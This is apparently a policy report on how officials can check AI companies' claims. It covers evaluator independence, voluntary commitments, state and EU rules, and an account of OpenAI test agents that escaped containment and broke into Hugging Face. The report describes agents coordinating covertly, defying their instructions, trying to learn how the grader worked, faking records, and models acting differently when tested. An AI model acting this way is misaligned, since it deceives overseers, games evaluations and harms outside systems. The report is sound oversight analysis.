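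A few days earlier, Anthropic had published four cryptography papers, including a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Because the mathematics was public, outside experts could estimate within days how much computation the attack would need. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. That number is itself far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The public knows much less about the attack that made governments act than about this one, which threatens nobody.

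Companies can sometimes prove an ability without explaining it. Cryptographers could publish some encrypted messages and invite the companies to decrypt them. This test would reveal which algorithm was weak, though, and would work only if the attack was already practical, at least against short keys. Governments could also let a few cryptographers with no ties to the companies examine the findings in secret and publish an opinion on how serious the weakness is and how much expert help the models needed.

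Whether an official needs any of this depends on the decision. Governments already wanted everyone to move to the new standards because of quantum computers, so the British confirmation is enough reason to hurry, but not enough to justify banning models that are good at mathematics.

### An account of an incident: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents got out of the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI published its explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published theirs the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at the non-profit METR, and Greenblatt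 is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, also a non-profit.

The two accounts agree on most of what happened. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began sharing their work. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

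OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues emphasize different motives. OpenAI names the search for answers online as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had already worked out the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected an automated grader to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI also describes this, and adds that the real grader made no such check. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would help against agents that steal them, but not against agents that already have them and are trying to disguise how they got them.

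Some critics think OpenAI has made its own carelessness sound like a rebellion by machines. Akhil Verghese, the founder of an AI software company, told Townhall that the models "did exactly what they were told to do" and were not adequately contained. Abhi Kumar, another company founder, said that nobody was watching the agents during the test.

The critics have a strong case on containment, and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what these signs meant, so OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and within days the agents were communicating again.

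But the agents did not follow their instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, these allowed only one method of solving each task, and the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Poor containment explains how they reached Hugging Face, but not why they disregarded the instructions. A regulator who accepted only the critics' explanation would ask for stronger containment and neglect the training that made the agents so prone to escaping it.

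Townhall also reported that OpenAI's engineers saw what was happening and let the test continue, but it did not say who established this. OpenAI says it discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI responded, so their report neither supports nor refutes the accusation, which officials should treat as unproven.

The investigation by METR and Redwood is the best evidence on the incident, and the investigators explain its limits unusually well. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators had secured the right to describe the terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the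 main model, which a regulator would particularly want to know.

According to The Decoder, METR has described the access a thorough investigation of this kind would need. The table compares that with the access the investigators got.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of one model, but not the one behind about 95% of the agents |
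| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The Indian Express criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms and limiting the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents' misconduct had gone on for two months. OpenAI also asked the investigators to add a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The test had contributed, since its creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete by the permitted method. The question was sensible, but it also suited OpenAI, because the answer moves some of the blame from its model to the test.

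Wijk and colleagues checked whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant records. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their collection. From this they estimated that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Officials can ask for the same sort of check whenever a company chooses which documents to hand over.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. One investigator half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Some of the records were also false, because the agents had learned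 to disguise their actions. About 7% of the records contained small, obvious fakes, and the investigators may have missed subtler ones.

An official can therefore rely on the report for the broad outline of what the agents did during that week. But so far there is only OpenAI's word that its new safeguards will work, and no one can say how unusual the incident was. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that it seemed unprecedented but that he could not be sure while reporting remained voluntary. California does require some incident reports, but the public has no right to see them.

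### A promise about conduct: voluntary commitments

Developers also make claims about their own future behaviour. In 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on AI, including commitments on outside testing, security and research on risks to society. Sixteen companies had signed up by mid-2024.

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all sixteen companies in their 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and eleven companies got zero.

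Those eleven companies may still have protected their models. The researchers scored only what companies had made public, so a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would get zero. The scores show how far public evidence confirms that the companies kept their promises. For an official, this matters almost as much as whether they kept them, since a commitment that nobody can check gives little assurance.

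The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may explain part of the fall. Still, the low average suggests that companies disclose less than the industry's promises of openness imply.

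A company can also change a promise openly. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world might become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. That may be true, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. Officials who had counted on the pause could do nothing about its removal.

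Anthropic postponed training its next advanced model that autumn, although its policy no longer committed it to pause on its own. A company may behave better or worse than its written policy, so a voluntary commitment is mainly evidence of what its leaders intend at the time. The commitment is more informative if the company must give notice before changing it and outsiders can see whether the company is keeping it. The White House accord of September 2026 is weak by that standard because the audit reports go to the companies' own boards.

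### A checklist for officials

An official without technical training could put these questions to a company:

1. What are you claiming, in one sentence that could turn out to be false?
2. What did you test, how many times and under what conditions?
3. How could a model pass this test and still cause harm in real use?
4. What other tests did you run, and what were the results?
5. Who did the testing, who paid them and what could they not see?
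6. Could they have published a bad result without your permission?
7. Who outside the company has confirmed the claim, and did they examine the evidence themselves?
8. If this is a promise, who can change it, and how would we know if you broke it?

The official should ask for written answers from a named person, because a false written statement is easier to punish than a vague remark at a meeting. A developer may have a good reason to refuse to answer. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have publicly answered the second question about cryptography without helping attackers. The official should then ask who has seen the answer and whether that person depends on the company.

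The checklist can't detect a competent lie. Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX, and they could have filled in a form like this without difficulty. The checklist also won't reveal a danger that the company has missed, or a model that behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. In both cases, the official would be wrong about the model even though the company had answered every question honestly. Somebody outside the company has to test the model to find those problems.

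## How independent are the outside evaluators?

Developers decide what outside evaluators get to see, though the evaluators mostly control their own analysis. In September 2026 no law required a developer to let outsiders test its models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A developer could therefore choose its testers, set the test dates and refuse the same testers access the next time.

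### What evaluators do

Some evaluators test what a model can do, such as hack a company or help someone build a biological weapon. For these tests, SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biology, asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters. Other tests look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for.

Evaluators also examine companies' safety practices. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies, according to METR's *Updates*.

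Outside tests can change a company's product. FAR.AI, a research group, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, but refused when asked directly for the same thing. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge had a reason to present the work favourably, because it was explaining a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, but a change that large would be hard to dismiss.

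Developers and their critics both see a use for outside testing, but they disagree about when it is needed. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told a workshop at Princeton that companies now "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton CITP. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that outsiders can confirm safety claims and add expertise "in appropriate contexts", but the developer currently decides which contexts are appropriate.

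### Who pays, and who can refuse?

METR takes no payment for its assessments of developers. But Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It does this because it wants evaluation to become an established profession, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it tests, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

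Those rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but they can't stop it from hiring a different evaluator next year. An evaluator with five equally large clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves after a harsh report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?" METR avoids that problem but has to keep its donors happy instead.

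| Evaluator | Who pays for the work | Who controls what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors and some government bodies; developers provide free use of their models | METR writes its reports, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the one on Hugging Face |
| Apollo Research | Generally the client | Apollo publishes more or less detail depending on the risk |
| SecureBio | Sometimes the developer | SecureBio; developers can have business secrets removed, but not bad results |
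| Accenture's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements |
| US testing centre | The US government | The government; the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026 |

Outside evaluators all need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Governments can also interfere. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

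SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model illustrates evaluators' weak bargaining power. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the five business days the two organisations had agreed on, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped to write, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The shortfall is public only because AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

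An evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. METR worked with the developer on 12, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can also test a model with private weights without the developer's help once it is released, but by then the public is already using it.

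Evaluators' terms have improved since 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's staff did their early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. They asked people not to call that work an audit. By 2026, METR was publishing its own reports and had secured the right to describe the terms of the Hugging Face investigation.

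At METR's strictest level of confidentiality, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss the model by codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This protects trade secrets and probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. But if outsiders don't know an evaluation took place, they can't notice that its results were never published. METR could reduce this problem by publishing a yearly count of its evaluations, including those it had to keep private, without naming the companies.

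### METR's money

METR has grown quickly. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC, citing METR's tax filing, puts its total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million. The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Large grants are not entirely new to METR, whose *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropic donors.

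METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It also says that its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, foundations and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. The institute's support for METR is relevant when officials weigh the same warning from both organizations.

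OpenAI paid no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits, equal to roughly 3% of METR's contributions in 2024. The credits are a weaker inducement than a fee because they paid for the analysis, not salaries. They still make METR dependent on OpenAI in practice, because without them it would have needed another way to read more than a thousand very long records in a few days.

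The investigators were more worried about access than about money. They wrote in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They stand by their conclusions but say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission is the clearest evidence that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still have the company's wishes in mind while writing.

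### Shared donors, staff and outlook

Critics also say that evaluators have overly close personal ties to the companies, or are too close to the AI safety movement, the network of researchers and donors who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. There is a good deal of truth in both complaints. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff. Some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

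Some of METR's donors have ties to the industry too. The group lists support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. The ban on donations from company employees, as stated on METR's website, does not mention investors or former executives. None of this shows that a donor has influenced a finding, but a rule meant to keep out company money should probably also cover large shareholders.

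METR answers that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority, and that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. It told NPR that its new conflict policy balances "required skills and potential bias". That is a reasonable aim, because the field is so small that a strict ban on personal ties might leave nobody able to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

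Ties to companies could make evaluators too lenient, while ties to the safety movement could make them too alarmed. METR's stated mission includes giving early warning that people could lose control of AI, and its donors presumably share that concern, so concluding that there was little to warn about would be awkward for METR. Its non-profit status will therefore not reassure someone who shares David Sacks's suspicion that warnings serve the largest developers.

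Researchers in this network sometimes report good news. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that today's AI systems are not cheating on tasks to pursue a long-term goal. His statement is more believable because it doesn't help anyone raise money for AI safety.

The movement's outlook may affect which questions evaluators ask more than what they find. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their systems, so a ministry that relied on it alone would learn very little about discrimination or privacy. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that found people from poorer regions consistently underrepresented among evaluators of AI's social impact. Testing by several organisations with different interests would help more with these gaps than stricter conflict-of-interest rules at any one of them.

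Hiring evaluators from outside the movement can make the commercial conflict of interest worse. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has an agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Accenture has far more money than METR and could afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fee, but a damning report might also hurt Accenture's own sales.

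Government institutes don't need developers' money, but ministers may want good news about an industry they are trying to attract. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government testers whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) now gives "confident adoption" of AI as one reason for the network's work. Testers can pursue that goal honestly, since people have good reason to adopt a product that passes a hard test, but it means that public evaluators also have a result they would prefer.

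### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave only one reason, how Korbak had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni reported hearing that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this to imply a leak of company secrets and denied sharing any.

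Wang's case was different. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was access to an executive's email. Wang had once needed that access for work and said the IT department had not removed it. Wang nevertheless thought the dismissals signaled to the remaining staff that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

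OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

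The three researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety leaders, asking the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The commentator thezvi, who sides with the three, points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

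Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three mishandled. The company may have had a good case, since an employee who gives trade secrets to an evaluator without permission has broken a real rule, even if the evaluator keeps them secret. But a company could also use that rule as an excuse to remove a critic.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI acted fairly. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company assembled its records. A researcher who isn't sure what is allowed will probably say less in the next investigation. The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside organisations, which would take the company little effort and protect both sides.

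Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. On 22 October METR published its critical review of OpenAI's monitoring system, so OpenAI at least did not block that report. But the review covered the system as it stood in July, well before the firings, and whether METR gets access to future models will be a better test of the relationship.

### What an independent test still cannot show

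Even an evaluator with unlimited money and no conflicts of interest would face scientific problems. Mallen told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the test's particular settings. For example, a model may refuse to help with an attack in a single conversation but help when a user splits the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

Testing gets harder as AI systems become more complicated. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results can vary for more reasons at each step from a single model to a complete product, and then to several agents working together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone. A test of one isolated agent might have shown that it was inclined to cheat, but not what 700 of them would do together.

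Models also increasingly recognise tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Evaluators will see it break instructions in only 0.2% of tests. If they run more tests, they will measure the 0.2% more precisely but get no closer to the true 2%.

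Better access can reduce this problem by letting evaluators study records of how a company's own staff use a model, where it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce, who also chairs the group behind AEF-1, told NPR that evaluations remain among the industry's best evidence about safety. He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to name a better source of evidence about an unreleased model.

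### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

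Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. Working with the regulator, they randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new rules. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

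Under the old system, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. They showed 7% of plants exceeding the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent checks showed 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors at the plants under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The share of false passes fell from about 29% under the old rules to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so their honesty depended more on who chose and paid them than on their character. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

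The experiment tested several changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, because they could expose a dishonest auditor. AI evaluations would be harder to check this way. Two engineers measuring the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers, but two evaluators may reasonably disagree about how to test whether a model is deceptive.

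METR and SecureBio also differ from the auditors in Gujarat because they want to find problems, and nobody has shown that they falsify results. The experiment is a stronger warning about a future market in which dozens of commercial firms compete for developers' business than about these two groups. CNBC reported that investors are already putting money into commercial testing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests, raised $40 million in August 2026 and had grown from eight to about 30 employees that year.

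### Remedies and what they would cost

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. If five developers each contributed $20 million a year, the fund would receive $100 million annually. That is more than METR raised in its best six months of fundraising, and a small expense for companies that have raised tens of billions.

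A pooled fund stops one developer from punishing one evaluator, but all the developers may prefer lenient evaluators, and the Forum belongs to them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. Developers could supply the money while somebody else decides who receives it. Contributions would also need to be compulsory, or a company could leave the fund after a bad report.

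Public money has different risks, because a government can cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrasses it or a company it favours. Multi-year contracts offer some protection. SecureBio says it belongs to a group, led by FAR.AI, that the EU has hired for three years to study whether AI makes chemical, biological and nuclear threats more accessible.

A third party, such as a regulator or an independent fund, could choose the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If one qualified evaluator would judge a model safe, a second borderline and a third unsafe, a developer that knows them well will hire the first every time. Under random assignment, it would get that evaluator only a third of the time.

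Random assignment works best when the auditors are interchangeable, and AI evaluators usually aren't. A team that is excellent at testing a model's hacking skills may know nothing about biological viruses. The regulator would need to choose among specialists in each field, and some fields may have only two or three. It would also need enough expertise to tell which ones were good.

**Guaranteed access and publication.** A law could guarantee evaluators a minimum period with a model and access to a version without safeguards. Extending the period from four business days to 20 would delay a release by about three weeks if the developer had no other work to finish first. That could be expensive in a competitive market. Evaluators could start earlier on an unfinished version, but their results might not apply to the released one.

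Giving evaluators more access also creates more places where secrets can leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held the most dangerous versions of several companies' models would be a much more attractive target, so it would need security that a small non-profit may struggle to afford.

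The publication rules in SecureBio's policy are a sensible model. A developer may identify confidential business information for removal but may not hide poor results, and SecureBio tells readers whether the removals affect its conclusions. Somebody neutral should settle disagreements about what is confidential, but OpenAI had the final say in the Hugging Face investigation.

Compulsory access would also help with the worry Wijk and colleagues described in their footnote. If developers had to admit investigators after every serious incident, investigators would have no reason to fear that a harsh report would keep them out next time.

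Many useful testers have no agreement with a developer. The "safe harbor" that Bommasani and colleagues want would protect these testers from lawsuits if they act in good faith. That protection is of little use to a researcher who loses access halfway through a study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) also asks developers to promise not to close good-faith researchers' accounts.

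The developer should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A developer that decides alone could protect researchers who find minor faults and threaten those who find serious ones. An independent panel could decide instead, but it would need staff and would have to move quickly, because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. This protection costs much less than compulsory access, but it applies mainly to models that the public can already use.

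It would not have helped Korbak or Balesni either, since they were employees. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, so it does not cover an ordinary conversation with METR. An access agreement could fill that gap by naming the employees who may speak to the evaluator, listing what they may share, and forbidding the company to punish them for sharing it.

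## What part should companies have in making the rules?

Hardly anyone wants officials to write AI rules without consulting AI companies. In April 2026 the news site Semafor asked three people how much influence the companies should have, and Chalfant published their answers. All three thought officials should learn what the companies know, but they disagreed about how much the companies should shape the rules.

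### Three answers

Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that studies corporate influence on the US government. Hauser wants officials to collect as much information from companies as possible, but thinks AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Companies exist to enrich their shareholders, Hauser argues, so nobody should assume they are acting for the public. This argument is strongest for the details of a law. Whoever drafts a bill makes hundreds of small choices about definitions, thresholds and exemptions. A company can make each of these choices in its own favour without saying anything false, and busy legislators may not notice.

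Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks the main problem is that officials lack expertise. They often don't know what to ask. Companies know more about what new models can do and how well evaluations work, and rules that ignore this knowledge might fail or even cause harm. Chilukuri wants the government to catch up, but that will take time and the need for rules is urgent, so the government needs industry's help in the meantime.

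A recent bill supports Chilukuri's point. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. An expert could have pointed this out, but that expert would not need to work for a developer.

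Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future. Leamer argues that keeping companies out would produce "ignorant policy", because the people who build models understand them best. Rules written without them could be obsolete before they take effect. For example, a rule that covers only models above a certain amount of training would miss smaller models that a new method made just as capable, and the companies' engineers would probably learn of that method first. Leamer also wants academics, officials and voters to take part.

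Leamer's group has an interest in light rules, but its argument about obsolete rules is still sound. Hauser never proposed shutting companies out, however, so the argument doesn't rebut Hauser's position. An engineer can warn officials that a threshold is out of date without choosing the new one, and knowing how a model works doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk the public should accept. Chilukuri's argument is harder for Hauser to answer, because officials who can't judge what companies tell them may copy what companies suggest.

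Much therefore depends on whose word officials take when they decide that a model is safe enough. The table compares seven arrangements on that point.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Whose word officials rely on |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September; voluntary | The companies' |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | The developers', in documents they write |
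| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | The developers', in documents they write |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | The developers' and usually outside evaluators', though the EU can run its own tests |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; its co-author is rewriting it | Private verifiers that the government licenses and the developer hires |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic has shown it to congressional offices | Evaluators that the developer may pay, and then a judge |
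| American AI Security Act | In committee | The National Security Agency (NSA) |

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the September accord with Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord relies mainly on the companies to check themselves, because even the outside auditors report to the companies' boards.

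Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A developer has a reason to expose a competitor's failures, but it can't inspect the competitor's unreleased models.

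The accord's advantage is speed. Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier models when the companies signed, and the text says legislators may later turn its steps into law. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If Congress copies those standards, the companies will have written much of the law that regulates them.

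### State laws

California's SB 53 is process regulation, and its regulators depend mostly on what developers write about themselves. Developers must report safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives officials some leverage if a document turns out to be wrong. They would still need a leak, an accident or an outside test to discover the error.

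New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. An office with its own staff could in time rely less on what developers tell it, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

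According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Illinois's law, SB 315, differs from those in California and New York mainly in requiring independent audits. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for general-purpose models are broad. Thirteen independent experts, with contributions from about 1,000 organisations and individuals, therefore wrote a code of practice that explains how companies can meet them. Signing is voluntary. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

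Companies that sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. They must normally also have qualified outsiders evaluate each model. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The AI Office, like California's regulators, starts with what developers report. But since August 2026 it has had the legal power to check those reports by demanding documents and testing models itself, and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

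Critics such as Birhane and colleagues say the drafters weakened the code's protections for human rights. The final text requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four dangers: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each company has more freedom to decide whether a risk to fundamental rights needs the same assessment.

The companies had leverage because a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it, and developers had separate workshops with the experts during the drafting. This makes the complaint plausible, but it doesn't prove that the companies caused the change or that the longer list would have protected people better.

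Protecting developers' secrets was a harder problem for the drafters. The European think tank interface argued that outsiders could evaluate models in a secure setting that protected commercially sensitive details. It also wanted governments to fund grants and competitions so that there would be enough evaluators. Otherwise, the exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator could become the norm.

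### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would place developers in three tiers. Companies in a higher tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
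|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or started to | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year |
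| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

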